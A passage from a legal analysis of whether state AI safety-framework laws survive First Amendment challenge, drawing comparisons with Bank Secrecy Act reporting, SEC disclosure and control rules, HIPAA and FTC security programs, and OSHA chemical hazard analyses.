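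Judge Morris Sheppard Arnold (1995), in *United States v. Sindel*, rejected that argument for the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court. He wrote that courts had protected people from compelled speech only when the government made them spread a particular political or ideological message. The IRS wanted Sindel only to pass on information his clients had voluntarily given him, not to tell the public anything he disagreed with. Arnold also cited a concurrence in the 1943 flag salute case that said people may have to speak when essential government operations require it, as when a court compels a witness to testify.

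Arnold's claim about political messages was doubtful even in 1995, because *Riley*, which he did not discuss, had already extended the protection to plain facts. *NIFLA* has made his narrow reading harder still to defend. His distinction between informing the government and addressing the public is easier to defend, since neither *Riley* nor *NIFLA* involved a report to officials. A later court quoted the Eighth Circuit's *U.S. v. Sindel* (1995) when it rejected a compelled speech challenge to a sex offender registration law, which required offenders to tell officials where they live.

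A newer version of the form in *Sindel* asked the filer to check a box if a payment was a "suspicious transaction". Arnold saw serious problems under the Sixth Amendment right to counsel in making a lawyer give that opinion about a client. He did not have to resolve them, because Sindel had used the newer form only for the client with the two $10,000 payments, and attorney-client privilege already excused Sindel from saying more about her. The case therefore supports requiring a business to give officials names and amounts, but it does not decide whether the government can also require an opinion.

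### Claims against the Corporate Transparency Act

The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 gave opponents of financial reporting another mandate to challenge. It required millions of companies to tell FinCEN who owned or controlled them and to provide each person's name, birth date, address and identification number. FinCEN had to keep the information confidential but could share it with law enforcement and certain others.

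Seven people challenged the act in Oregon, arguing that it compelled speech and interfered with freedom of association, along with many other claims. In *Firestone v. Yellen*, Judge Michael Simon (2024) denied a preliminary injunction because the plaintiffs had not shown that they were likely to win. The ruling helps the government only a little, because it came from one trial judge at an early stage and the plaintiffs had offered no evidence.

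Challengers to the Corporate Transparency Act in Alabama also made separate arguments about compelled speech and association, as the outline of their brief in Tax Notes' *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* shows. The trial court ruled for them because it found that Congress lacked the power to pass the act. The judge did not decide the speech claim, according to Crowell & Moring's *Federal District Court Rules Corporate Transparency Act Unconstitutional*. The Eleventh Circuit later upheld the act.

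In Texas, the Center for Individual Rights' *Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024) argued that the act would expose people associated with a company's expressive activities. The trial judge blocked the act because it exceeded Congress's power, and the Supreme Court put that order on hold. When the group asked the justices in May 2026 to hear the case, it relied on Congress's limited powers and the Fourth Amendment, according to its case page, *Texas Top Cop Shop, Et Al. v. Todd Blanche, Et Al* (2026). It no longer made the First Amendment argument, perhaps because its lawyers thought the argument was weak or preferred to concentrate on the issue on which they had already won.

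Most companies no longer have a reason to bring such a claim. In August 2026, FinCEN permanently exempted US companies from the reporting requirement, according to Morrison Foerster. The requirement still applies to certain foreign companies registered to do business in the United States, but they must report only owners who are not Americans.

### FinCEN's rewrite of the program rule

FinCEN is also revising the rule on written programs. It published a proposal on April 10, 2026 and took comments until June 9, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026). Three banking regulators issued a matching proposal in April, and the Federal Reserve followed in July. The program rule was still a proposal in late October. If FinCEN adopts it unchanged, it will take effect 12 months after the final version comes out, according to K2 Integrity's *FinCEN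 AML/CFT Proposed Rule* (2026). The FDIC (2026) announced that on November 17 FinCEN proposed a companion rule on how institutions check their customers.

The proposal separates establishing a program from implementing it. A bank would first have to set up the four required parts, with a compliance officer based in the United States, and then carry out the program "in all material respects", as Mondaq's *Modernizing AML/CFT* explains. A small lapse would not necessarily count as a failure to implement the program. Regulators would concentrate on significant or systemic failures, which can bring large fines. In August 2026 FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for willful violations of the Bank Secrecy Act, its largest such penalty against a broker-dealer.

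The rule would also require a written risk assessment as part of a bank's internal controls. Covington's *FinCEN Proposes Reform of AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) notes that an explicit requirement would be new for most financial institutions, although their supervisors have long expected an assessment. This weakens the bank program as a precedent for mandatory risk assessments. Many banks have written them for years because examiners expected it, and that practice gives a court less guidance than an express legal duty that has survived a court challenge.

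An AI developer's duty to write and follow an internal safety program closely resembles a bank's duty to maintain an anti-money-laundering program, and the developer's duty to report critical safety incidents to a state office resembles a bank's duty to report suspicious transfers. The Bank Secrecy Act is a much weaker precedent for making developers publish their frameworks, because banks do not have to publish their programs.

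## Securities compliance rules and the limits of First Amendment coverage

Securities law requires some firms to write internal controls that, like banks' compliance programs, stay unpublished. It also requires public companies to disclose a great deal to the public. Because so many of these rules govern what firms write or say, some lawyers have treated the whole field as outside the First Amendment. If they were right, a state could defend an AI framework law by comparing it to Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules. Courts have never fully accepted this view, and several recent rulings are hard to reconcile with it.

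### The internal duties

Three sets of federal rules require securities businesses or public companies to control their own risks. The SEC adopted a rule for investment advisers in 2003. Congress enacted accounting rules for public companies in 1977 in response to revelations that American companies had paid bribes out of hidden funds, and added a yearly assessment in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. In 2010, the SEC adopted a rule for brokers whose computers send orders directly to stock exchanges.

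| Part of the duty | Investment advisers (rule 206(4)-7) | Public companies (accounting controls) | Brokers with market access (rule 15c3-5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write | Policies reasonably designed to prevent violations of the Investment Advisers Act | Accurate books, and records that support management's assessment | Supervisory procedures and a description of the firm's risk controls |
| Follow | Carry out the policies under a chief compliance officer | Maintain controls that keep employees from spending money without authority | Block erroneous orders and orders above preset limits |
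| Check | Review the policies every year | Management assesses the controls every year, and larger companies also need an auditor's opinion | Review the controls every year, with a certification by the chief executive |
| Publish | Nothing from the manual | Management's conclusion and any auditor's opinion | Nothing |

An investment adviser might write a procedure for dividing a popular new stock among its clients, so that the best customers don't get all of it. SEC examiners can read that procedure, but competitors and the public can't. Only the accounting rules make a company publish a judgment about its own controls, and no court appears to have struck down that requirement as compelled speech. Those rules also come closest to the audit that Illinois will require of AI developers.

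### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US stocks in 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the firm lost more than $460 million in one morning.

Knight used an automatic router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the exchanges. In late July 2012, it installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program starting on August 1. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last, which still held an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003. In 2005, it moved the code that signaled to Power Peg when an order was filled, but didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. The new code also reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on.

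When trading began, the eighth server kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already bought or sold. The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks in roughly 45 minutes. Knight ended up about $3.5 billion long in some stocks and $3.15 billion short in others. Its systems had e-mailed staff 97 error messages mentioning Power Peg before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. During the crisis, employees removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off the old function there too.

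Some of the failures the SEC found were technical. For example, one account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. Other failures involved documents. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check an installation on the router, and no guidance for staff on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Its description of its controls left out a major trading group. The chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when he should have certified that its controls did comply. The SEC counted that as a violation even though it accepted that the wording was an honest mistake.

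Knight agreed to pay $12 million in October 2013, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

The Knight case gives regulators a good argument that written documents are part of controlling a dangerous activity. The SEC concluded that a written procedure for "a simple double-check" could have prevented the episode. It also found that the staff who carried out Knight's periodic reviews had to spend considerable time fixing the written description of the controls before they could judge the controls themselves. But Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court considered whether the SEC could punish a firm for an incomplete document or a badly worded certification.

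The market access rule requires controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risk, so the SEC could also penalize Knight for having a poor plan. The state AI laws don't give anyone that power. This difference matters for the speech question as well as for safety, because a court can more easily call a document incidental to conduct when the law sets its own standard for the conduct. A state would have to rely on the developer's duty to follow its framework, which regulates what the developer does, but only after the developer has decided what to promise.

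### Is securities law exempt?

Lawyers who think securities rules fall outside First Amendment coverage often quote *Ohralik v. Ohio State Bar Association* (1978), in which the Supreme Court upheld the punishment of a lawyer who visited a young woman in the hospital after a car accident to sign her up as a client. In passing, the Court listed kinds of communication that governments regulate "without offending the First Amendment", including "the exchange of information about securities", corporate proxy statements, price information shared among competitors, and employers' threats against workers who organize.

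That sentence is weaker support than it seems. It was a passing remark, and the securities cases the Court cited involved a misleading press release and a misleading proxy statement, not a rule requiring an honest company to publish something. The wording could also mean either that the First Amendment doesn't cover this speech or that it protects it only weakly.

In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court avoided deciding whether the First Amendment protected investment newsletters. The SEC had revoked the registration of Christopher Lowe's advisory company after he was convicted of crimes that included taking a client's money, and it then sued to stop him from publishing the newsletters. The Court ruled for Lowe on statutory grounds, reading the Investment Advisers Act to exclude genuine publishers. Its decision to avoid the constitutional issue suggests that securities law is not simply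 exempt from the First Amendment. Justice Byron White, writing for three justices, would have held that the First Amendment protected the newsletters. He distinguished an adviser who takes charge of one client's affairs from a publisher who writes for strangers. Lower courts later built a theory of "professional speech" on that distinction, but in *NIFLA* the Supreme Court declined to adopt it.

The most helpful decision for the government is *SEC v. Wall Street Publishing Institute* (1988), from the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. The SEC accused a stock market magazine of running flattering articles about companies in return for benefits that it hid from readers. The court held that the government could require disclosure of such benefits. It reasoned that securities regulation would be unworkable if all speech used to sell securities had full protection, and that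 the government's power over such speech was at least as broad as its power over commercial speech. The court thus applied a lenient standard but still treated the speech as covered by the First Amendment, and the case involved something close to deception. After *NIFLA* and *Chiles*, a government would struggle to use the decision to justify a new category of less-protected speech.

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer's *The Boundaries of the First Amendment* (2004) is the best-known account of why the question so seldom comes up. Schauer pointed out that securities law, antitrust law and much of criminal law constantly regulate words, yet judges and lawyers rarely think of the First Amendment when they apply them. He doubted that any theory of free speech could explain this pattern and thought that politics, history, economics and professional habit explained it better. A government that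 cites Schauer for a rule of law has a problem, because he was only describing where coverage stops, and habits can change once someone has a reason to sue.

Ribstein (2011), in *The First Amendment, the securities laws and hedge funds*, called securities law's supposed exemption from the First Amendment constitutionally questionable from the start. He argued that the First Amendment applies to any securities rule that burdens the publication of truthful speech, and he expected *Citizens United*, the 2010 decision protecting corporate political spending, to bring the issue to a head.

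### Telling the SEC and telling everyone

A month later the D.C. Circuit decided a case brought by Full Value Advisors, a hedge fund that bought stakes in companies and pressed their managers for changes. Investment managers who hold at least $100 million in certain securities must send the SEC a list of their holdings every quarter. The SEC publishes the list unless it grants an exemption or confidential treatment. The fund said publication would drive up the price of its targets before it had finished buying. It asked the SEC for both an exemption and confidential treatment but refused to hand over the list, and it argued that even giving the list to the SEC was compelled speech.

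In *Full Value Advisors, LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2011), the D.C. Circuit found the objection to publication premature, since the SEC might still agree to keep the list secret. It rejected the objection to telling the SEC, because the agency would be the fund's only audience. The court compared the filing to an income tax return and relied on *Sindel*, the Eighth Circuit case about large cash payments. It asked only whether the requirement was a rational way to decide who deserved confidentiality. It also quoted *Ohralik*'s line about securities, which it took from a dissent by Justice Stephen Breyer, and said the principle applied even more strongly when only the SEC would see the information.

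The D.C. Circuit's decision is good authority for AI laws that require developers to send officials incident reports and internal-use summaries in confidence. It may also support requiring some explanations, because a fund that wants confidential treatment has to describe its investment strategy and say why disclosure would hurt it. But the court did not discuss those explanations separately, and it did not decide whether publication is constitutional.

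The conflict minerals case concerned what companies had to publish. In 2010 Congress required public companies to investigate whether the gold, tin, tantalum and tungsten in their products had financed armed groups in or near the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and to report the results to the SEC and on their websites. Some had to state that a product had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The D.C. Circuit's *Natl Assoc. of Manufacturers, et al v. SEC, et al* (2015) reaffirmed an earlier ruling that forcing companies to make that statement violated the First Amendment.

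Judge Raymond Randolph, writing for the majority, confined *Zauderer* to advertising and product labels at the point of sale, so its lenient test did not apply to a yearly report. The requirement then failed the *Central Hudson* test. The government argued that disclosure would ease the humanitarian crisis by cutting the armed groups' income, but Congress had held no hearings on the provision's likely effect, and some evidence suggested that buyers were avoiding the region and putting miners out of work. Randolph also wrote that the required phrase was neither purely factual nor uncontroversial, because it was a metaphor for moral responsibility that made a company "confess blood on its hands".

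Judge Sri Srinivasan dissented. He wrote that companies issuing securities make many kinds of disclosures to investors, and that no one thinks the "garden-variety" ones raise a significant First Amendment problem. Randolph replied with a line from Dickens mocking the idea that whatever exists must be right. He added that this rule was unlike the SEC's others, because the SEC itself had said the rule's purpose was humanitarian and had little to do with protecting investors. The two judges disagreed less about ordinary financial disclosure than about how far its long acceptance could justify a new kind of disclosure rule. The decision struck down only the prescribed statement and left the other reporting requirements in place.

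Eight years later, the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, was much more willing to accept mandatory disclosure. The SEC had required companies to explain why they bought back their shares. A company may do so because it thinks the shares are underpriced, which is good news for investors, or only because a higher share price will increase its executives' pay. Business groups argued that a company's reasons are opinions and that buybacks are controversial.

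The Fifth Circuit's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. SEC* (2023) rejected both arguments. It applied *Zauderer* to an SEC filing unrelated to advertising and held that a company's explanation of its own reasons is purely factual. The company could write the explanation itself, and the rule didn't interfere with its other speech. The court still threw out the rule that December on administrative-law grounds, because the SEC had not properly addressed comments on the rule's costs and benefits.

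This reasoning would help a state defend several AI duties, including the duty to justify a change to a framework, but it has two weaknesses. Both sides accepted that the rule concerned commercial speech, so the Fifth Circuit never examined the issue. The court also considered itself bound by its own 2022 decision in *NetChoice v. Paxton*, about requiring social media companies to explain why they removed posts. The Supreme Court vacated that decision in 2024.

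### Settlement terms and the right to deny

Starting in 1972, the SEC would settle an enforcement case in which it imposed a sanction only if the defendant promised not to publicly deny the allegations. Knight settled under this policy. Critics called the policy a gag rule, and twelve people and organizations asked the Ninth Circuit to hold it unconstitutional in all its applications.

In *Powell v. United States Securities and Exchange Commission* (2025), the Ninth Circuit rejected a challenge to the SEC's policy of requiring defendants who settle to promise not to deny the charges publicly. Its grounds were narrow. People can waive constitutional rights, as defendants do when they plead guilty, and a defendant who wanted to keep denying the charges could go to trial. If a defendant broke the promise, the SEC could only ask a court to reopen the case. The panel did not suggest that securities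 law was exempt from the First Amendment. It warned that using the policy to stop criticism of the SEC would probably raise serious problems, and that silencing defendants to protect public confidence in the agency would be improper.

In May 2026 the SEC dropped its policy on denials in settlements and said it would not enforce the no-denial promises it had already obtained. The SEC's *Rescission of Policy Regarding Denials in Settlements of Enforcement Actions* (2026) gives mostly practical reasons, among them that the agency knew of no case it had tried to reopen. Bloomberg Government's *SEC ‘Gag Rule’ Cancelation Removes a Settlement Bargaining Chip* (2026) notes that the release did not address the constitutional issues, although the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, praised criticism of the government as an American tradition, according to Reed Smith's *SEC ends decades old gag rule*. On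 June 29 the Supreme Court declined to hear the challenge to the policy, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which had urged the Court to take the case. The refusal was not a ruling on the merits, and the justices had little reason to take the case once the policy was gone.

### Safety frameworks as securities disclosure

It is settled that the government can punish fraud in the sale of securities, and lower courts have let it demand confidential information for its own use. Ordinary financial disclosure to investors is safe in practice, since even Randolph distinguished his case from it. Judges disagree about published reports that serve some other public purpose, and about whether *Zauderer* applies outside advertising. Almost everyone assumes the internal program rules are valid, though they have rarely been challenged in court.

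Before the governor signed Illinois's SB 315, the law firm Akerman called the bill's approach "loosely analogous to federal securities laws". The firm explained that the bill would make developers disclose their safety policies and let the public, rather than the state, judge which models are good or bad. States will probably make the same comparison in court, since a judge has already likened California's required climate reports to the risk disclosures that companies make to the SEC.

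The analogy to securities disclosure rules fairly describes an AI developer's publishing duties, but it misses the duty to comply with the framework. The disclosure rules mostly require a company with a reckless business plan to tell investors about it, whereas an AI developer must also do what it promises in its framework. The adviser compliance rule is a better match for that duty because it requires a firm to write policies and carry them out.

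The analogy to securities disclosure is riskier as a First Amendment defense. Randolph distinguished the conflict minerals rule from ordinary securities disclosure because it aimed at a social good rather than at protecting investors. The AI laws also serve a social good, and most of the people they protect don't invest in AI companies. On that reasoning, a safety framework is more like the conflict minerals report than ordinary securities disclosure.

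A state could answer that SB 315 doesn't prescribe any wording. Developers describe their own methods and don't have to call their products tainted or dangerous. The disclosure is also more directly connected to its intended benefit, because the developer that writes the framework controls the model, while an electronics company's website notice could affect a militia only through a long chain of buyers and smelters. The state would still need evidence that *publishing* the framework makes anyone safer.

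Akerman bases its own prediction on *Zauderer* rather than the securities analogy. It expects the bill to do fairly well because frameworks, audit results and incident reports describe internal processes and events and take no ideological position. That reasoning is convincing for the date of an incident but less so for a forecast of whether a model could help someone build a weapon. A judge who shared the D.C. Circuit's view that *Zauderer* covers only advertising and labels would not need to make that distinction, because a safety framework on a company's website is neither. The D.C. and Fifth Circuits' decisions don't bind the federal courts in California, New York or Illinois, so judges there could follow either one or neither.

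## Written information security programs for health and financial data

Hospitals and nonbank lenders, like investment advisers, write compliance programs that they mostly keep internal. The programs protect files such as patient records and loan applications, which can harm people if a thief copies them. Federal agencies issued the two main rules in 2002 and 2003 and let businesses decide much of what their programs contain.

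### The HIPAA Security Rule

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, or HIPAA, requires "reasonable and appropriate" safeguards for health information. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) filled in that phrase with the HIPAA Security Rule, which covers health insurers, most hospitals and doctors, and contractors that handle their electronic patient data. Under the text in the eCFR's *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*, a hospital has to do four main things:

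1. Analyze its risks, through an "accurate and thorough assessment" of what could expose, corrupt or block access to patient data.
2. Reduce those risks to a reasonable and appropriate level. It may weigh its size, its technology, the cost of each measure, and how likely and serious each risk is.
3. Work through a list of specific safeguards, which HHS has marked either "required" or "addressable".
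4. Keep its policies and the required records in writing for six years after it creates them or last uses them, whichever is later.

The required safeguards include backing up data, giving each user a unique login and disciplining staff who break the policies. The addressable ones include encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. A hospital must adopt an addressable safeguard if that would be reasonable. If it wouldn't be, the hospital must write down why and adopt an equivalent measure where one is reasonable.

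Automatic logoff, for example, is addressable. An emergency department might decide that locking screens after two minutes would endanger patients by making doctors waste time typing passwords. It would have to record that reason, and it might install badge readers that lock a screen when the doctor walks away.

The government makes the hospital write an opinion here, just as it makes a bank explain why a transfer looks suspicious. But the Security Rule doesn't require the hospital to publish its reasons or routinely send them to HHS, and officials usually read them only after something has gone wrong.

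### The FTC's Safeguards Rule

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a 1999 banking law, required several agencies to set security standards for financial institutions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, issued its Safeguards Rule in 2002 for businesses that bank regulators don't oversee, such as mortgage brokers and payday lenders. Each of these businesses must have a written information security program, as the Federal Register's *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2021) explains.

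The FTC added much more detail in 2021 and a breach notice requirement in 2023. The table lists the main elements in the eCFR's *§ 314.4 Elements*, using a mortgage broker as the example.

| Element | What the broker must do | What the broker decides |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified individual | Put one person in charge of the program | Whom to choose, including an outside contractor |
| Written risk assessment | Set criteria for ranking threats and judging existing controls, and describe how it will handle each risk | The criteria, and which risks to accept |
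| Safeguards | Limit access, encrypt customer data, require a second proof of identity at login, and log users' activity | Some substitutes, if the qualified individual approves them |
| Testing | Monitor systems continuously, or stage a mock attack every year and scan for weaknesses every six months | Which method to use |
| Incident plan | Write down goals, roles, communications and how it will fix weaknesses | Nearly all of the content |
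| Board report | Have the qualified individual report in writing at least once a year | Which matters are important enough to include |
| Breach notice | Tell the FTC within 30 days of discovering a breach that involves at least 500 consumers | Very little |

The breach notice is close to a form, listing the broker's name, the type of information involved, the dates if known, the number of people affected and a general description. Law enforcement officials can ask for a delay if telling the public would impede an investigation, which implies that the notice may become public.

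### Rules about process

Both rules are mainly *process-based mandates*. They govern how a business decides on its precautions, including which questions it must answer, but leave many of the precautions to the business. For example, a village clinic and a research hospital must both consider who could steal their records, but they can reasonably reach different conclusions.

A firm's risk analysis and safeguards must still be adequate. HHS can penalize a hospital for a careless risk analysis or for safeguards that leave an unreasonable risk. The FTC's rule also became less purely process-based in 2021, when the agency amended it to make encryption and multi-factor authentication the default.

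This approach suits a regulator that knows less about each firm's computers than the firm does, and it lets precautions change with technology. It also makes written documents more important. If HHS ordered hospitals to encrypt every laptop, an inspector could check the laptops. When a hospital chooses its own precautions, the inspector needs its documents to find out what it chose and why. A government lawyer would say that the documents exist only to protect the data, so any burden on speech is incidental. A challenger could reply that the burden is not incidental, because the regulation works through the writing.

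### MD Anderson's unencrypted laptop

The University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center lost three unencrypted devices in 2012 and 2013. A thief took a laptop holding data on 29,021 people from a faculty member's home, and an intern and a visiting researcher each lost a thumb drive. HHS imposed a penalty of $4,348,000, made up of $1,348,000 for failing to encrypt, at $2,000 a day, and $3 million for disclosing patient data.

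In the HHS Departmental Appeals Board's *The University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center* (2018), an administrative judge upheld the penalty, relying heavily on the center's own documents. Since 2006, its manual had required encryption or access controls for data leaving the premises. The center rated mobile devices a high risk in 2007, announced an encryption project in 2008, and put laptop encryption on hold in 2009 for lack of money. Mass encryption began only in May 2012, just after the laptop theft.

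The judge accepted that the regulations didn't specifically require device encryption, but wrote that once MD Anderson had chosen that method, "it was obligated to make it work." A panel of the HHS Departmental Appeals Board agreed in *The University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center* (2019).

The center then took the case to the Fifth Circuit. HHS conceded that it couldn't defend a penalty of more than $450,000, according to Justia's *University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center v. HHS* (2021), and the court gave four reasons for throwing out the whole penalty as arbitrary and unlawful.

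The most important issue was the wording of the encryption safeguard, which requires a hospital to "implement a mechanism" to encrypt data. MD Anderson had several, including encrypted drives, e-mail encryption and an agreement that staff signed, according to Covington's *M.D. Anderson Wins Appeal Over $4.3 Million HIPAA Penalty* (2021). The court held that this was enough, because the regulation set no standard for how well a mechanism must work or how widely staff must use it.

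Midpage's *MD Anderson v. HHS* (2021) summarizes the court's other three reasons. Losing a device does not "disclose" its contents unless someone outside the organization receives them, and HHS couldn't prove that anyone had. HHS had not penalized another hospital, Cedars-Sinai, for a comparable loss, and hadn't justified the difference. It had also misread the statute, which capped penalties for this level of fault at $100,000 a year.

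Daniel Solove, a privacy law professor, criticized the ruling on the blog of his training company, TeachPrivacy. He agreed that HHS had drafted the rule badly and thought the penalty was too high. But he called it "ridiculous" to accept a mechanism that doesn't work, and said the court should have required a reasonably effective one. That seems right, especially since other parts of the Security Rule require measures that reduce risk to a reasonable level. HHS had based its case on the narrower encryption provision.

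None of the court's four grounds involved the First Amendment, but that is weak evidence about what the amendment permits, because MD Anderson is part of a state university and a state institution probably has no free speech rights to assert against the federal government. The case is more useful as a warning that enforcement can discourage candor. HHS used the center's frank descriptions of its own weaknesses against it, which gives other hospitals' lawyers a reason to make their next risk analyses less frank.

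HHS still enforces HIPAA. In June 2026, it announced that it had settled a ransomware investigation with the employee health plans of Spencer Gifts, a retail chain (HHS, 2026). Such settlements leave courts few chances to interpret the rules.

### Speech claims about sharing data

Businesses and doctors have raised First Amendment objections to privacy laws, but those disputes were about who may see or share data. Trans Union, a credit bureau with files on 190 million adults, sold marketers lists of names and addresses. A department store, for example, could buy the names of everyone in one area code who had both a mortgage and a credit card with a $10,000 limit. The FTC ordered the company to stop because the Fair Credit Reporting Act limits the use of information that lenders rely on to grant credit.

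In *Trans Union Corporation v. Federal Trade Commission* (2001), Trans Union argued that the order restricted its speech and had to survive strict scrutiny. Judge David Tatel of the D.C. Circuit rejected that argument. Relying on a 1985 Supreme Court case about a false credit report, he reasoned that the lists deserved less protection because they interested only the company and its customers and had nothing to do with any public issue. He also found that protecting the privacy of credit data was a substantial interest and that Congress didn't have to choose the milder option of letting consumers opt out.

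The D.C. Circuit reaffirmed intermediate scrutiny when Trans Union asked it to reconsider (FindLaw, *Trans Union Corp. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n*, 2001). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2002. Justices Anthony Kennedy and Sandra Day O'Connor dissented, calling the D.C. Circuit's approach to commercial speech "novel", according to the Consumer Data Industry Association's *Credit Header*.

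Their doubts later gained support in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), when the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted selling and using pharmacy records for drug marketing. Kennedy wrote for the majority that a law like HIPAA, which allows disclosure only in a few well-justified circumstances, would present "quite a different case". The *Trans Union* reasoning is therefore less secure than it was in 2001, though HIPAA's limits on sharing look fairly safe.

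In 2001, the Association of American Physicians and Surgeons sued in Texas over HIPAA's separate Privacy Rule. It argued, among other things, that the rule would make patients afraid to speak frankly to their doctors. A federal judge dismissed the suit in 2002, and the Fifth Circuit affirmed in an unpublished decision that does not bind later panels.

Neither Trans Union nor the physicians challenged a duty to write a security program, because both disputes began before the two security rules took effect. No prominent First Amendment challenge to the written programs seems to have followed in the two decades since.

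### The unfinished revision of the Security Rule

In January 2025 HHS proposed a much stricter Security Rule, but it has not finalized it. Higgins and Hafkey (2026), in *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*, report that the government's latest regulatory agenda moved the proposal from a May 2026 target for final action to the list of long-term actions. HHS completed a HIPAA rule late in 2026, but the GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* shows that it changes the Privacy Rule instead.

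The proposal would end the distinction between required and addressable safeguards, so hospitals would lose much of their freedom to document a reason for not adopting a safeguard and do something else instead. They would also have to meet stricter rules on encryption and logins, run a penetration test every year, scan for vulnerabilities every six months, and audit their own compliance annually.

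HHS received more than 4,700 comments. The EHR Association's *The Security Snooze Button* (2026) gives the view of companies that make electronic health records. HHS had estimated that the yearly audit would take two hours. The association put one developer's total effort to comply at more than 12,700 hours, and it wanted requirements that vary with an organization's size and risks. Its members have a stake in the rule because they would bear some of these costs, but HHS's two-hour estimate is hard to believe for a hospital-wide audit.

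The EHR Association also found some of the new requirements too vague. In *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026), it objected that HHS would require passwords to follow "current authoritative source recommendations" without naming any source.

The stricter version might be easier to defend on free speech grounds, because it requires only that a laptop be encrypted and doesn't make anyone write an argument for why encryption is unreasonable.

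### Patient records and model weights

The security rules most closely resemble the AI laws where those laws deal with model weights. A hospital's security program and the part of a developer's framework on securing weights would address many of the same topics, including who can open the files, how staff would notice an intruder, and what they would do after a theft.

Unlike HIPAA, the AI laws set no "reasonable and appropriate" standard for that security. But they expressly penalize a developer that departs from its framework, which avoids much of the dispute in *MD Anderson*. If a developer promises in its framework to encrypt every copy of the weights, one unencrypted copy breaks the promise. If it promises only "a mechanism for encryption," it could argue, as the hospital successfully did, that having a mechanism is enough even when some copies are left unencrypted.

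The analogy to information security programs is weaker for assessments of catastrophic risk. A mortgage broker assesses threats to its own systems from its own logs and test results. An AI developer must also judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon, which requires predictions about other people and about science that experts dispute. The developer must publish a summary of its conclusions, while the broker keeps its written assessment in its files unless investigators ask for it.

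## Hazard analyses at chemical plants, from internal study to restricted disclosure

A chemical plant that handles enough of a dangerous substance must predict in writing how its equipment could kill people. This makes chemical safety law a closer match than the data security rules for the catastrophic risk assessments in the AI laws. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates these plants to protect their workers, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates them to protect people outside the plant.

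### The accidents behind OSHA's standard

In 1984, a leak of methyl isocyanate in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. OSHA then looked into American plants that made or used the chemical and found that its own rules mainly covered daily exposure, not large accidental releases. In August 1985, a release at a plant in Institute, West Virginia, injured 135 people. OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), which announced the final standard, also lists a 1989 disaster at a Phillips 66 plant in Texas that killed 24 people and a 1990 accident at an Arco plant that killed 17.

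OSHA concluded from its special inspections after the West Virginia release that detailed equipment specifications would "tend to freeze technology". It preferred to regulate how companies manage their hazards. In November 1990 Congress ordered OSHA to issue such a standard and listed 14 requirements for employers that it had to include, most of which involve writing.

The standard covers more than 130 toxic and reactive chemicals above set quantities, such as 1,500 pounds of chlorine, and large amounts of flammable liquids and gases. The eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* requires a plant to collect written information about its chemicals and equipment, analyze the hazards, and write operating procedures. The plant must also train its workers, inspect its equipment, issue permits for welding near a covered process, and review any significant change before making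 it. It must start an investigation within 48 hours of an accident or a serious near miss, and audit its compliance every three years. The auditor can be an employee, whereas Illinois will require AI developers to use an outside auditor.

OSHA can also fault the plant's precautions themselves. For example, inspections and tests must follow "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices", so a plant can't comply by writing down a lax testing procedure and following it.

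### A chlorine line with a failed valve

The central document is the *process hazard analysis*, a study of what could go wrong and what would stop it. The team that writes it must include people with engineering expertise, an employee who knows the particular process, and someone who knows the method of analysis.

The standard lets the team choose its method. In a what-if analysis, members ask questions that begin with "what if". A hazard and operability study is more systematic, with the team combining words like "more" or "less" with measurements like pressure or flow. A sample worksheet from Primatech, a software vendor, applies "more" to the pressure in a chlorine rail car. It lists fire as a cause and the car's relief valve as a safeguard, then covers what would happen if that valve failed.

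Suppose a water treatment plant keeps three one-ton containers of chlorine. The gas flows from a container through a line to the equipment that treats the water. If a detector senses a leak, an automatic valve should shut off the flow. A what-if analysis of that valve might produce the following entries, in a slightly fuller format than the Department of Energy (2004) gives.

| Part of the worksheet | The team's entry |
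|---|---|
| Question | What if the line leaks and the automatic valve sticks open? |
| Cause | Moisture has entered the line and corroded the valve |
| Consequence | Chlorine fills the room and could kill a worker who is changing a container |
| Existing safeguards | A gas alarm, and a hand valve on the container |
| Assessment | Unlikely but very serious, because a worker would have to walk into the gas to reach the hand valve |
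| Recommendation | Install a device that closes the container from outside the room, and test the automatic valve every month |

The plant's managers must then answer the recommendation in writing. OSHA first proposed requiring plants to carry out every recommendation. Many companies objected, and the Fertilizer Institute, a trade group, argued that a team needs the freedom to make broad suggestions "at risk of being wrong". OSHA agreed and required plants only to resolve each recommendation. The managers here might order the remote device by June but decline the monthly tests, recording that each test interrupts drinking water disinfection and that testing every three months is enough.

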